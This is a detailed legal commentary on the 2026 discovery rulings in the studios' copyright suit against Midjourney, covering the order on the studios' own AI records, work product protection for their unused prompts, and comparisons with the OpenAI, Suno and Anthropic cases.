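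Neither of the 2025 opinions considers unclean hands or industry custom, the idea that a practice may be fair because reasonable people in the business accept it. Stein came closest to custom when he addressed OpenAI's claim that the newspaper's AI use would show how reasonable OpenAI's own copying had been, which can affect damages. He replied that the newspaper's use of other companies' AI did not show what OpenAI had reasonably believed. That does not settle whether the training practices of several large studios could be evidence of a custom.

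### From a New York newspaper to Los Angeles studios

None of these rulings binds a Los Angeles court, because a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other trial judges, even in the same district. Richlin and Kronstadt must follow the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, while the New York judges also drew on Second Circuit decisions, which cover New York. The rulings still carry some persuasive weight because Los Angeles judges apply the same Copyright Act and the same discovery rule. Stein's decision adds less weight than a district judge's approval might suggest, since Stein found only that Wang had not clearly erred.

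The main factual difference is whether the copyright owner trains AI models or only uses them. The Times said that any AI tools it developed ran on other companies' models, for which it paid, while Midjourney alleges that the studios may be training their own. If they are, they cannot rely on the distinction that Stein drew between the Times and Oracle. If they only subscribe to other companies' tools, the New York rulings fit their situation well.

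Midjourney needs some discovery to establish which is true, but not necessarily much. The Times submitted a sworn statement that it did not train its own language models. OpenAI disputed the statement, and Stein said that Wang's conclusion would stand without it. A similar statement from each studio would cost far less than a search of its files, although Midjourney would have reason to test it by questioning a witness.

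Disney's custom Adobe models fall somewhere between training a model and using another company's. Adobe trained them, but partly on Disney's designs and for Disney's use. Stein did not count building tools on another company's language model as training one, which favours Disney. But the Times was not described as having a model retrained on its own archive, so the two situations are not fully comparable.

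The tools' output also differs. OpenAI said Times staff might use ChatExplorer to translate articles, write photo captions or analyse subscription data. A studio that uses AI to make videos of its characters for the public is working in the market it accuses Midjourney of harming. That ties its records more clearly to the fourth factor, especially if the studio blames Midjourney for losses that its own AI videos may have caused.

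### The music cases

A court in Massachusetts considered almost exactly that theory in a lawsuit by record companies, including Universal Music Group's UMG Recordings, against the AI music generator Suno. Suno wanted records of the companies' own use of AI tools, arguing that this use might explain part of any fall in their market share. Levenson (2026), in *Order Regarding Discovery Disputes*, refused the request on 6 April 2026, ten weeks before Richlin's order. The magistrate judge accepted that such documents could conceivably be pertinent, but called the possibility "speculative" and the relevance "tangential". The judge found that the burden and the intrusion into a potential competitor's business both outweighed that relevance.

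This is a closer precedent for the studios than the newspaper case, because Suno, like Midjourney, sells a service that generates entertainment. But part of the reasoning is less helpful to them. Levenson thought the record companies' own uses were unlikely to raise the same copyright questions because the companies own the recordings. That reasoning applies when a company trains AI on its own catalogue, but not when it trains on other people's work.

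AI developers have had somewhat more success with discovery about licensing. In October 2025 Levenson had partly granted Suno's request for discovery about the record companies' plans to rely on licensing agreements under the fourth factor, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Levenson grants in part Suno’s request for discovery* (2025). But in the April order Levenson denied Suno documents about AI licences that the companies had negotiated but never signed. The companies had already produced their completed agreements, and Levenson thought the rest unlikely to advance any significant issue.

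In *Concord v. Anthropic*, another music case, a California magistrate judge let the AI company Anthropic investigate the prompts that music publishers had used to gather evidence, according to *Split decision* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025). That ruling concerned tests for a lawsuit, not a copyright owner's everyday use of AI. The clearest example of a court ordering disclosure of everyday use is Richlin's own decision, which required the studios to produce "some data" on their AI use (Atkins, *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*, 2026).

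## The order on the studios' AI documents, June 2026

Midjourney and the studios could not agree on how much the studios should disclose about their AI work, so Midjourney filed a motion to compel in March 2026. A discovery dispute had already gone before the judge that month, according to Graphic Policy's *Midjourney Files a Motion to Compel against Disney and Warner Bros*.

Richlin decided the motion on 15 June. The studios could withhold the prompts they had tried but left out of their complaints, because those were work product. Richlin granted Midjourney part of what it wanted on AI documents. Midjourney challenged the order two weeks later, and Kronstadt questioned its limits in August.

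### Midjourney's requests and the studios' offer

Hiru News' *Midjourney demands studios reveal AI use in legal battle* (2026), which reprints a Variety story, lists some of the AI records Midjourney wanted, including business plans, research reports, training datasets, model weights and presentations about AI to the studios' boards. Midjourney also wanted data on how the studios use AI to make and market films and programmes.

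A training dataset could show whether a studio had copied other people's pictures. A business plan could show whether it meant to sell AI-made pictures to the public, and a board presentation might explain why it had paid for licences or decided against them. But plans and presentations also tend to cover budgets, staffing and talks with software suppliers, which have little to do with copyright.

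Tushnet reports in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that the studios had offered documents showing when they had authorised AI images of the asserted works for consumers. They had also offered documents "sufficient to show" their business plans, roadmaps, research reports and other studies concerning generative AI intended for consumers, along with approvals of such projects. The offer covered both actual and proposed projects.

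The studios objected to producing documents about third-party datasets, and Hiru News reports that they would not disclose anything about internal AI tools. Their lawyer, David Singer, opposed the motion by arguing that they were asserting "the same rights any copyright holder would assert against any infringer". If so, a studio's own AI work is no more relevant to the case than its own DVD factory would be to a lawsuit over pirated DVDs.

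Richlin rejected most of Midjourney's arguments for wider disclosure, but not all of them.

### Transformative use and the *Warhol* decision

On the first fair use factor, Midjourney argued that if the studios were building diffusion models with the same technology, training techniques and public data as Midjourney, that was "a powerful concession that such models produce something fundamentally new and useful".

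Richlin relied on the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine publisher. The Court held that this licence served much the same purpose as the photograph, which could also illustrate a magazine story about Prince. It did not decide whether other uses of the portrait might be fair. Richlin read the decision to mean that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. A studio's use of a diffusion model would therefore not establish whether Midjourney's use is transformative.

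Tushnet doubts that the principle fits and asks whether this is the same purpose with a different user. The objection is a good one if the facts are as Midjourney alleges. If a studio and Midjourney both collect public pictures to teach a model to draw, there is no obvious reason under *Warhol* to treat the two acts of copying differently. Their purposes differ only later, when the studio uses its model to plan a film and Midjourney sells subscriptions to the public.

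Richlin's conclusion can still hold despite that objection, because a studio's decision to train a model is poor evidence that the model is transformative. The decision shows that the studio expected the model to be useful, and perhaps that its lawyers thought the risk acceptable. A court decides whether a use is transformative by comparing its purpose with that of the original work, and plenty of copying is useful without having a new purpose, as a pirate streaming site is to its viewers.

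This defence of the ruling depends less on *Warhol* than on the New York decisions in the OpenAI litigation, which focus on the defendant's use of the plaintiff's work.

### Public benefit and market harm

Under the fourth fair use factor, a court may weigh the public benefits of the copying against the copyright owner's losses, as the Supreme Court did in *Google v. Oracle*. Midjourney could argue that Hollywood studios help prove image generators' value to the public by adopting them. Richlin answered that the Supreme Court had not made public benefits relevant in every case. In *Google*, the Court considered the consequences of Google's copying, not what Oracle did in its own business.

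That is a fair reading of what the Supreme Court wrote about public benefit, but when the Court assessed market harm, it also considered Oracle's business, including its failure to enter the phone market. Records of a studio's attempt to sell AI-made pictures would be much closer to that evidence than records of how much time a studio saves on concept art, which are therefore of little use to Midjourney.

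On market harm, Richlin said the relevant evidence was the studios' losses and the ways Midjourney's copying might "kill demand for the original". Most records of internal AI work would contain neither. An AI-generated storyboard seen by a dozen people at Universal would not change how many customers buy a film or a licensed poster.

Midjourney had some success with AI images and videos intended for consumers. Richlin held that the studios' approval of such material is relevant to market harm if it features the asserted works. For example, if Disney blamed Midjourney for a fall in sales of licensed *Star Wars* pictures, another AI service that Disney had approved to make such pictures might account for some of the fall. Suno made a similar argument in the Massachusetts music case, but the judge found it too speculative to justify discovery.

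These documents could also help the studios. A record of Disney approving AI-made pictures of Yoda on negotiated terms would support the claim that a market for authorised AI pictures exists and that Midjourney is undercutting it. Records of Disney's plan to let people put Yoda and Darth Vader into Sora videos are obvious candidates for disclosure, even though the deal with OpenAI collapsed.

### Industry custom and *Wall Data*

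Midjourney argued from industry custom that if the studios train AI on other people's work without permission, the practice is normal and a court should be readier to call it fair. The main authority was *Wall Data Inc. v. Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department*, a 2006 Ninth Circuit decision. The department had installed software on more computers than it had licences for, and the court rejected its fair use defence. But the court also wrote that fair use is appropriate where a reasonable copyright owner would have consented, meaning where custom or public policy at the time would have defined the use as reasonable.

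Richlin called that passage dicta, meaning remarks that were not necessary to the court's decision and so do not bind later courts as a holding does. Tushnet comments that this is contrary to what one might have thought was happening two decades ago. The passage is a general statement of when fair use applies, and it comes from the appeals court whose decisions Richlin must follow. But the sheriff's department lost, so the court did not excuse anyone's copying because it was customary.

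Richlin accepted that custom can sometimes matter when a court weighs fair use, but added that judges do not excuse infringement because "everybody else is doing it". Richlin thought Midjourney's argument belonged under unclean hands, a narrower defence.

The passage in *Wall Data* concerns what a reasonable copyright owner would have agreed to, which limits how much the studios' datasets could prove. If a studio took a photographer's pictures without asking, that would show how the studio behaves when it copies others' work, but not that the photographer consented or that the studio would consent to someone else copying its films. An internal policy that anyone may train on public pictures would be better evidence, because the studio would have trouble explaining why its own pictures were an exception.

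Midjourney asked for policies, but Tushnet does not list them among the documents the studios must produce. However, the studios also agreed to provide documents about some related matters.

Richlin nevertheless found that records of AI training were somewhat relevant to custom, and therefore ordered the studios to produce some of them, but only for generative AI intended for consumers.

### The test for unclean hands

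Under the test Richlin applied, Midjourney would have to show that the studios had committed serious misconduct that directly related to their infringement claims and injured Midjourney personally. Richlin concluded that nothing Midjourney had requested would establish both the direct relation and the injury.

Suppose the documents proved Midjourney's allegation and showed that a studio had downloaded a million photographs from the internet to train a tool for planning scenes. Midjourney would first have to call that serious misconduct, which is awkward because its main defence is that training on public pictures is lawful. A defendant may plead inconsistent defences, but the stronger Midjourney's fair use argument is, the harder it becomes to call the same practice misconduct when a studio does it.

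The link to the lawsuit would also be weak, because Disney's rights in Yoda do not depend on how Disney obtained somebody else's photographs. The law firm Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* explains that the defence requires misconduct directly related to the claims and "not merely similar industry behavior".

Injury is the hardest part for Midjourney to prove, because the studio's downloading would have harmed the photographers rather than Midjourney. Tushnet remarks that the lawsuit does harm Midjourney by preventing it from competing. But the downloading is not the source of that harm, since Disney could have brought the same lawsuit even if it had never trained a model. If being sued were enough, every defendant could satisfy the requirement. Midjourney would have a better case if a studio had built a rival image generator by taking pictures from Midjourney's service in breach of its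 terms.

### What the studios must produce

Richlin rejected these arguments but still found the requested material "potentially relevant" to the market for the asserted works or their value, to industry custom and to unclean hands. The last finding is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion that none of the material would establish unclean hands. It may be that the relevance standard in discovery is low enough to include material with some possible bearing on a defence that will probably fail. Richlin then turned to proportionality and decided that the studios' offer was mostly enough.

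| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| Business plans, roadmaps, research reports and other studies about developing or training AI intended for consumers, and approvals of that work | The studios agreed to produce documents sufficient to show these |
| Contractors' authorised use of AI intended for consumers | The studios agreed to produce documents sufficient to show this |
| The studios' approval of AI images or videos intended for consumers and featuring the asserted works | Richlin ordered documents sufficient to show this |
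| Actual or contemplated development or training of AI to make such images or videos, including training datasets, data sources or model weights | Richlin ordered documents sufficient to show this |
| Development or training of AI not intended for consumers | Richlin refused this as irrelevant or disproportionate |

Privileged documents remain exempt throughout.

The order on approvals added little, because the studios had already offered to show when they authorised such images. Its main effect was to let the court enforce that offer. The order on training was a bigger gain for Midjourney, because the studios had objected to producing documents about third-party datasets. If a studio used such a dataset to train a model that makes pictures of Batman for the public, it can no longer use that objection to withhold everything about the dataset.

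Several press reports missed this. Grant (2026) wrote in *Midjourney strikes back* that Richlin had "denied the company's request" for the studios to reveal how they use AI. Videomaker's *Midjourney says studios train their own AI on copyrighted work* correctly reported that Midjourney could demand information about consumer-facing AI, meaning AI whose images or videos are intended for the public, but then wrote that the judge had denied the request as irrelevant.

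The more careful accounts describe a partial win for Midjourney. Atkins reported the day after the ruling that the studios had to produce "some data", and Hiru News wrote that Richlin had denied Midjourney "broad information". The title of Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney’s motion to compel discovery* is also a reasonable summary, but the text goes too far in reporting that Richlin found the studios' AI use irrelevant to fair use. Richlin ordered the studios to produce documents about consumer-facing AI because they bear on market harm, a factor in fair use.

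Shumaker warns that some other headlines overstated the order by suggesting that it broadly required the studios to disclose their internal AI use. The firm's own explanation calls for some caution because it differs from Tushnet's more detailed account. Shumaker says Richlin allowed discovery on market harm, technological safeguards and the scope of the relief that the studios want. Tushnet confirms market harm but gives industry custom, not safeguards or relief, as the reason for ordering documents about training.

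### Consumer-facing and internal AI

The order on training covers a project only if the AI generates images or video, those outputs are intended for consumers, and they feature the asserted works. It would cover an AI-generated shot of Batman in a finished film, but not a storyboard for that shot, which the public never sees. It also would not cover an AI-generated city in a new film if no asserted character or other asserted work appeared in it.

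These conditions suit the question of market harm, because Midjourney's pictures of Batman might compete with a studio's own AI pictures of Batman for the same customers, but not with a storyboard. Under these conditions, the studios also do not have to search for every experiment in every department.

The conditions are much less suited to the question of custom. The studios say Midjourney infringed their copyrights as soon as it copied their works for training, whatever the model later produced. On that theory, the comparable conduct by a studio is its own copying for training, and it matters little whether the finished model draws storyboards or film posters. The order would not cover the records of a studio that trained an internal tool on a million unlicensed pictures, even though that is the conduct Midjourney alleges. Midjourney raised this objection when it challenged the order.

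Richlin held that training internal tools "would not provide evidence of industry customs and practices" relevant to Midjourney's fair use defence. There are reasons to give such evidence less weight, but they do not show that internal training is no evidence of custom at all. Midjourney sells a service to millions of people, so the most relevant custom may be that of companies that release AI products to the public. Copyright owners might also tolerate private experiments that they would not tolerate in a commercial service.

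Richlin also relied on proportionality, finding that even if the internal records were relevant, they were not relevant enough to justify the burden of producing them. To obtain the records, Midjourney must therefore overcome the findings on both relevance and burden.

The requirement that outputs feature the asserted works also narrows the evidence. A model built to draw Elsa from *Frozen* is likely to have learned from Disney's own pictures of her, as Adobe says of the models it customised for Disney's park designers. Richlin may therefore have opened to discovery the projects for which a studio had the most suitable material of its own, and those that relied on other people's pictures may remain closed. There could be exceptions, because a developer often starts with a general model trained on a much wider collection and then fine-tunes it on a studio's pictures. Where the general model's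 data came from could then matter more to Midjourney than the fine-tuning set.

The line between consumer-facing and internal AI is also not entirely clear. In the instruction on what the studios must produce about training, Richlin referred to "images and/or video outputs intended for consumers", but in explaining the refusal, Richlin referred to AI "tools not intended for consumers". A visual effects program that only studio staff can use is an internal tool, but its images may appear in a film made for consumers. The studio must disclose the program's training under the first wording, but could argue under the second that it need not. The first wording is the better guide to what the studios must produce because it comes from the instruction itself.

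If artists used the same model for private storyboards and later for a released film featuring Superman, the film would bring the model within the order. Warner Bros. could not then withhold all information about how the model was trained merely because most of its uses were private.

### Why "sufficient to show" is narrower than "all documents"

The studios must produce only documents "sufficient to show" each fact on the list, which limits discovery even where Midjourney won. For example, if Universal had approved an AI-generated trailer featuring one of the asserted characters, a signed approval naming the trailer, the tool and the date might be sufficient to show that authorisation. An order for all documents about the trailer would also require Universal to search for drafts, messages between the artists, supplier quotes and any complaint that the tool had copied someone's work.

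Under the narrower duty, Midjourney would mostly lose evidence of reasons and doubts. An approval form rarely records that a producer thought the licence fee too high, or that an artist asked where the training pictures had come from. Such remarks are more likely to appear in ordinary email, and they could bear on whether a workable licensing market exists. However, the narrower duty is much cheaper to meet and avoids the page-by-page review that made the New York Times's chat logs so expensive.

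When a studio must show which AI projects it approved, the phrase does not allow it to disclose only some of them. But the studio decides which documents meet the standard, and Midjourney cannot easily tell what is missing.

The standard also leaves room for argument about training data. Richlin included "training datasets, datasources, or model weights" among the things the studios' documents must show. A studio could argue that a written list of its data sources is enough, while Midjourney might insist on the dataset itself. A reliable list could be more useful to Midjourney than the weights, because weights are numbers, and it is hard to work out from them which pictures a model learned from.

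Unapproved use is another gap, because the documents on use concern what a studio authorised. Midjourney says that many dozens of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses. If an artist subscribed without asking anyone, the studio may have no approval to produce. A studio that never trained a consumer-facing model may also have no training documents to hand over. Midjourney would then have to use written questions or a deposition to find out whether the documents are missing because no such model existed.

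## The prompts the studios tried but did not use

In its motion to compel, Midjourney also asked for every prompt the studios and their agents had entered into its service while preparing the complaints, and every image they got back. The studios agreed to identify the prompts behind the images they published and to produce the other outputs generated alongside them. They withheld the attempts they did not use in a complaint. Richlin described these unused attempts as all that remained in dispute, in a passage quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

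### Why failed attempts could matter

Suppose a studio's lawyers try to generate a picture of one of its characters. The character might appear in 9 of 10 attempts, or in only 1 of 200. The complaint could print the same picture in either case, so its readers couldn't tell how often the character appeared. If subscribers made a million similar requests, they would get about 900,000 pictures of the character at the first rate and 5,000 at the second.

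The lower rate would not excuse Midjourney, because a copyright owner can sue over a single unauthorised copy. But it could matter to market harm, since a service that hardly ever draws Batman is a poor substitute for licensed pictures of Batman. It would matter most for prompts that name no character. Disney and Universal say that the prompt "Superhero fight scene" returned Spider-Man. Getting that result on the first try would suggest that the model reproduces Spider-Man very readily, while getting it only after 200 tries would be much weaker evidence of what an ordinary subscriber would see.

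The 200 attempts could be one prompt entered 200 times, because the model starts from new random noise each time and the results vary. Midjourney can check this without the studios' files. It will have the prompts behind the published images and it owns the model, so if it still has the version the studios used, it can run each prompt a thousand times and count the results. But the lawyers might have tried 200 different wordings and published the one that worked, in which case Midjourney could not learn about the other 199 by rerunning that prompt.

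Midjourney's argument to Richlin was partly about damages. The company said withholding the unused attempts would let the studios "artificially inflate the universe of allegedly infringing outputs" or pass off images they had engineered themselves as other people's infringement. The lawyers' attempts are presumably in the same database as everyone else's, so someone counting pictures of Batman could mistake a lawyer's test for a subscriber's infringement.

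Richlin thought the studios' unused prompts were too few to matter. Tushnet reports that they were "infinitesimal" compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works, and the parties were already finalising a method for sampling subscribers' records. Even 2,000 unused prompts compared with 20 million subscriber prompts would be one for every 10,000.

That answer is good on damages, but it doesn't fully address how hard the published images were to obtain. A few hundred failed prompts could change how a jury sees the pictures in the complaint, however many prompts subscribers typed. Subscribers' records are still better evidence of ordinary use. Chat GPT Is Eating the World notes that a British court drew a similar distinction in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, another image-generator case, between what an investigator can extract from a model and what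 users do with it.

### Why Richlin called the prompts "core" work product

The work product rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. The protection is nearly absolute for "opinion" work product, which reveals a lawyer's thinking. An opponent can obtain "fact" work product by showing a substantial need for it and an inability to get a substantial equivalent without undue hardship, as Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) explains.

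Richlin treated the unused prompts as opinion, or "core," work product, reasoning that they necessarily reveal what the studios' lawyers were thinking. For example, a lawyer might ask for Batman by name, then for a man in a bat costume, and then for a masked hero on a rooftop. The sequence would show that the lawyer was testing how little description the model needs, and the abandoned attempts would show which characters made weak examples.

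Midjourney's motion for review again demanded all the prompts and outputs, according to *Midjourney* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the filing. Midjourney argued that a plain request for a character is a fact typed into an outside service and reveals no legal strategy. Some of the published prompts fit that description, such as "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", which the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes from the Disney and Universal complaint. But Midjourney wanted the complete set, which could reveal much more than any single prompt.

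A magistrate judge in northern California once accepted a similar argument. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors who said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books attached the chatbot's summaries of those books to their complaint, according to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). OpenAI asked for the unsuccessful tests too. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs' Cherry-Picking* (2024) reports that the magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce them in June 2024, finding that the test results were "more in the nature of bare facts" than work product. The magistrate judge also found that the authors had given up any protection by putting many of the results in their complaint.

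The district judge overturned the order in August, less than two months after it was issued. The judge held that the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and contained the lawyers' opinions about how to question ChatGPT. Richlin's ruling follows the same reasoning.

Midjourney would not gain much by persuading a judge that the prompts are fact work product. It would still have to show that it could not reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere, which would be hard because it runs the service that received them. Its better arguments are that the prompts are not work product, or that the studios waived (gave up) the protection by their own conduct.

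### Midjourney's terms of service and its own records

Midjourney's terms of service make prompts and outputs public by default and give the company a licence to copy, display and distribute what users type. Midjourney argued that the studios waived protection when they entered prompts under those terms.

Richlin answered that disclosing confidential information is not enough to waive work product protection. Waiver also requires "an act inconsistent with the adversary system", and investigating a possible infringer before suing is a normal part of that system.

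The studios' position is a little awkward because their lawyers typed the prompts into Midjourney's own service, and lawyers ordinarily lose work product protection for material they show to their opponent. The service's default of public display makes the prompts even harder to describe as confidential. But nobody can test an image generator without giving it prompts. If the terms of service decided the question, any AI company could deprive future opponents of work product protection by writing a similar clause, which is a good reason to prefer Richlin's answer.

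Midjourney also objected that the studios had disclosed their tests selectively. The Ninth Circuit does not let a party use work product as both a sword and a shield, for example by relying on the helpful part of an investigation while hiding the rest. Richlin replied that treating every selective disclosure as a waiver would "virtually eliminate" the protection, because lawyers choose which facts to put in every court filing.

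That argument holds for most evidence. A lawyer who quotes three witnesses in a complaint does not have to hand over notes of interviews with ten others. The argument is less convincing for repeated tests of a system whose results vary, because one success in 200 attempts means something different from one in two.

Richlin's order spares the studios from having to assemble and identify their unused prompts, but Midjourney can still search its own records for prompts that the studios and their lawyers submitted. ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026) explains that Midjourney stores each prompt and its outputs together as a "job", so the unused prompts should be there unless somebody has deleted them.

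Midjourney could have difficulty finding the unused prompts, because a lawyer's request for Batman looks much like anyone else's. It could start with the prompts that the studios agreed to identify, then check what else the same accounts did. It would have more trouble finding an account whose prompts all failed. Anthropic faced a similar problem when music publishers sued it over its chatbot, Claude, and Anthropic asked for the email addresses and usernames of the publishers' investigators.

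### The numbers disclosed in *Concord v. Anthropic*

That case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, is the most useful comparison because Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen treated the content of failed prompts separately from their number. The publishers say Claude reproduces their song lyrics. By May 2025 they had handed over 4,659 records of the prompts and outputs they relied on. Anthropic also wanted the ones they had not relied on, arguing that the successes proved little if they had "required hundreds of unsuccessful attempts".

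Judge Van Keulen at first refused Anthropic's request for the publishers' unused prompts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Van Keulen agreed with the district judge in *Tremblay* that such prompts are work product. The publishers had waived some of that protection by relying on part of their investigation, but a waiver should extend only as far as fairness requires, and Anthropic had asked for everything. Van Keulen left Anthropic free to seek specific facts later.

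By October the publishers' plans were clearer. They intended to show that Claude's guardrails, the measures meant to stop it reproducing lyrics, had failed when their investigators tested them. Van Keulen concluded that Anthropic must then be allowed to find out how often the guardrails had not failed. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) sets out the figures that the publishers had to supply from a random sample of 5 million Claude exchanges:

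- how many of the exchanges came from the publishers or their agents
- how many of those produced song lyrics
- how many triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed to produce lyrics

Anthropic then wanted the same figures for about 15,000 other records, which it had found by searching for the publishers' songs. It said the counts alone would not reveal lawyers' thinking. The publishers replied that the figures could be highly misleading because these records were not a random sample. That warning is sensible, but a jury can hear it along with the figures. Van Keulen ordered the publishers to disclose the counts but barred Anthropic from asking about them in depositions, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

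In a further ruling on 18 December 2025, van Keulen compared the publishers' successful prompts to the numerator of a fraction and held that Anthropic could also "discover the denominator". In the invented example, the numerator is the one picture in the complaint and the denominator is the 200 attempts. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports that the judge also ordered a more detailed breakdown, with separate counts for disputed results.

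The December ruling went further for tests that the publishers had run after suing. Their investigator and other witnesses were going to testify that they had obtained lyrics with prompts that "anyone could do". Anthropic needed to see the failed attempts to question them properly, so van Keulen ordered the publishers to produce every prompt these witnesses had submitted, including any that lawyers had drafted. But the judge let the publishers withhold the content of the unused prompts from before the lawsuit. The publishers meant to use that earlier investigation mainly to show that lyrics were easy to obtain and that the infringement was wilful, and van Keulen thought Anthropic could challenge it with statistics alone.

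The unused attempts in the Midjourney case also come from preparing complaints. Van Keulen might well have protected their content too, so the two judges disagree less than they first appear to. They differ more clearly over the number of attempts. Chat GPT Is Eating the World says it is unclear whether Disney has disclosed how many prompts it took to produce its examples. That number would reveal far less about the lawyers' thinking than the prompts would, and Midjourney could have made a stronger case for getting it than for getting the complete set.

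Richlin does not have to follow van Keulen, and the facts differ in a way that favours the studios. Van Keulen reasoned from Anthropic's claim that its guardrails worked. Midjourney has conceded that it has no measures specific to the studios' works, so it has less need to count how often such measures succeeded.

The studios could still weaken their own protection. Cox (2026) warns in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* that a party may have to disclose its AI tests once it plans to use them as evidence, especially through a witness. If the studios called the person who made the pictures of Yoda to testify that making them was easy, Midjourney could make much the same argument as Anthropic. Midjourney would have less reason to make that argument if the studios relied on subscribers' records instead.

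### Tushnet's objection

Tushnet disagrees with Richlin's order. Many people believe that fair use should depend partly on how hard it is to make a model produce an infringing output, and the order makes that harder to investigate. Tushnet worries that it puts questions about guardrails and the probability of such outputs off limits.

The objection is strongest where only records of the lawyers' search could answer the question, as when they tried many wordings before finding one that returned Spider-Man. It is weaker for how the service generally behaves, because Midjourney can test its own model, and subscribers' records will show what people got when nobody was preparing a lawsuit.

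Tushnet suggests that shifting the burden of proof might help. A defendant would first offer evidence that it had tried to make infringing outputs hard to generate. The plaintiff would then have to do more to show that those efforts had failed, but might not have to reveal its lawyers' tests. The studios might use subscribers' records to show this. Tushnet calls this an "optimistic reading" of Richlin's reference to the millions of subscriber prompts, and Richlin did not adopt such a rule. Midjourney might also struggle to offer the initial evidence, since it has no measures that make the studios' characters hard to generate.

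## Midjourney's challenge to the order, June and July 2026

Midjourney filed a motion for review on 29 June 2026, asking Kronstadt to lift the limit that kept most records of the studios' internal AI work out of the case. Midjourney's lawyer, Bobby Ghajar, argued that a studio's private training of AI is as relevant as training for the public.

### What Midjourney asked for

The Next Web reports that the motion sought the studios' AI business plans, research reports, training datasets, model weights and board presentations. Midjourney wanted these whether or not the AI was meant for consumers. Under the June order, for example, a studio has to disclose a plan to let the public make AI pictures of Batman, but it can withhold a plan to have AI draw half of its storyboards.

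The training datasets and model weights are probably the most sensitive items. Anyone with the weights and the right software can run the model, so the studios would be giving a working copy of their tools to Midjourney, which sells its own image generator. The judge in the Suno case worried about a similar intrusion into a potential competitor's business. Courts often address this concern with a protective order, which can restrict secret material to the other side's outside lawyers and experts.

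If Midjourney wins, its lawyers would receive the records, and a judge would decide later whether a jury could see any of them. The Next Web left out the judge's decision when it wrote that a win would mean "Hollywood's own AI experiments become evidence".

### What the motion alleges about the studios

Ghajar put the central claims conditionally. "If Plaintiffs are doing the very thing they seek to punish," he wrote, the evidence "goes to the heart of" Midjourney's fair use and unclean hands defences. His sentence about storyboards also begins with "if", and Gizmodo's *Midjourney Thinks Hollywood Should Fess Up About Using AI* describes him as arguing what would follow if the studios have such tools.

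Other phrases in the motion sound more definite. Grant quotes the phrases "engaging in the very conduct they complained about", describing the studios, and "own unlicensed download and copying of millions of images", describing what they did. Either fragment could come from a longer sentence that was also conditional. None of the press accounts mentions a dataset, a witness or an internal document that would support these claims.

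Midjourney is therefore asking whether the studios train AI on unlicensed works, and its motion does not establish that they do. Shumaker likewise writes that the discovery dispute as a whole does not show that Disney or Universal did anything wrong. Some headlines blur the difference between copyrighted and unlicensed works. Videomaker's headline says that Midjourney accuses the studios of training AI "on copyrighted work", which would also describe a studio that trained a model only on its own films. The relevant questions are whether somebody else owned the works and whether the studio had a licence.

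Midjourney does not have to prove its allegation before requesting documents, because discovery exists partly to test such allegations. But the less evidence it has, the more easily a judge can conclude that an expensive search would probably find nothing useful. The studio employees' subscriptions add little evidence because they concern using AI, not training it.

### How hard it is to overturn the order

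Under Rule 72(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a district judge must change any part of a magistrate judge's order that is "clearly erroneous or is contrary to law" (Justia, *Rule 72. Magistrate Judges*). Midjourney had to meet that standard. Because the rule applies to individual parts of an order, Kronstadt could remove the consumer limit and leave everything else in place.

The rule also prevents a party from complaining later about a defect that it did not object to in time. Midjourney therefore had a reason to file the motion even if it expected to lose, because it might otherwise have been unable to raise the issue on appeal.

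The "clearly erroneous" test applies to findings of fact. An Oregon federal ruling published by FindLaw quotes the Ninth Circuit as saying that the reviewing judge needs "a definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". The reviewing judge may not simply substitute a different judgment for the first one. If Kronstadt merely thought that Richlin had undervalued the studios' internal records, that would not meet the test.

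An order is contrary to law if the magistrate judge misapplied or failed to apply a relevant statute, precedent or rule of procedure. Under the Oregon ruling, a district judge considers such legal questions afresh. But courts and commentators have disagreed about whether that is right for discovery, as IPBiz's *An open question on Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 72(a)?* (2017) shows. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 1992 that legal questions get full review. A standard treatise on federal procedure suggests that many discovery disputes are better suited to a more forgiving test, under which the district judge considers only whether the magistrate judge abused the discretion the rules allow.

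The difference could decide the motion. Richlin refused Midjourney the internal training records because they would not be evidence of a relevant custom and because, even if they were, they would not justify the burden of producing them. The first reason is at least partly a question of law, because it depends on what counts as a custom in fair use. If Kronstadt reviewed it afresh, Midjourney would only have to persuade him that its reading of the law was better. The second is a practical judgement about burden and usefulness, which a district judge has little reason to disturb.

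Midjourney's most promising approach was to connect the two. If Richlin misunderstood what custom means, Richlin also undervalued the internal records when weighing them against the burden of a search. Kronstadt could then set aside the finding on burden without disagreeing about how much work the search would involve.

### Internal training as evidence of custom

Ghajar wrote that if the studios train image models on other people's unlicensed work to plan films, that would "equally demonstrate that it is an industry custom, even among the studios themselves". Such conduct by the studios would be more persuasive than the same conduct by another AI start-up, because the studios make their living from copyright and AI companies have an obvious interest in treating unlicensed training as normal.

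Industry custom is not one of the four fair use factors, although the Copyright Act does not say that courts may consider only those four. In *AI Litigation Tracker*, a law firm's running summary of AI cases, Williams describes the June order as finding Disney's use of AI irrelevant to the four factors but potentially relevant to industry practice and unclean hands. That description omits the consumer-facing documents that Richlin ordered produced because they bear on market harm, but it fairly describes the arguments Midjourney had left for obtaining internal records.

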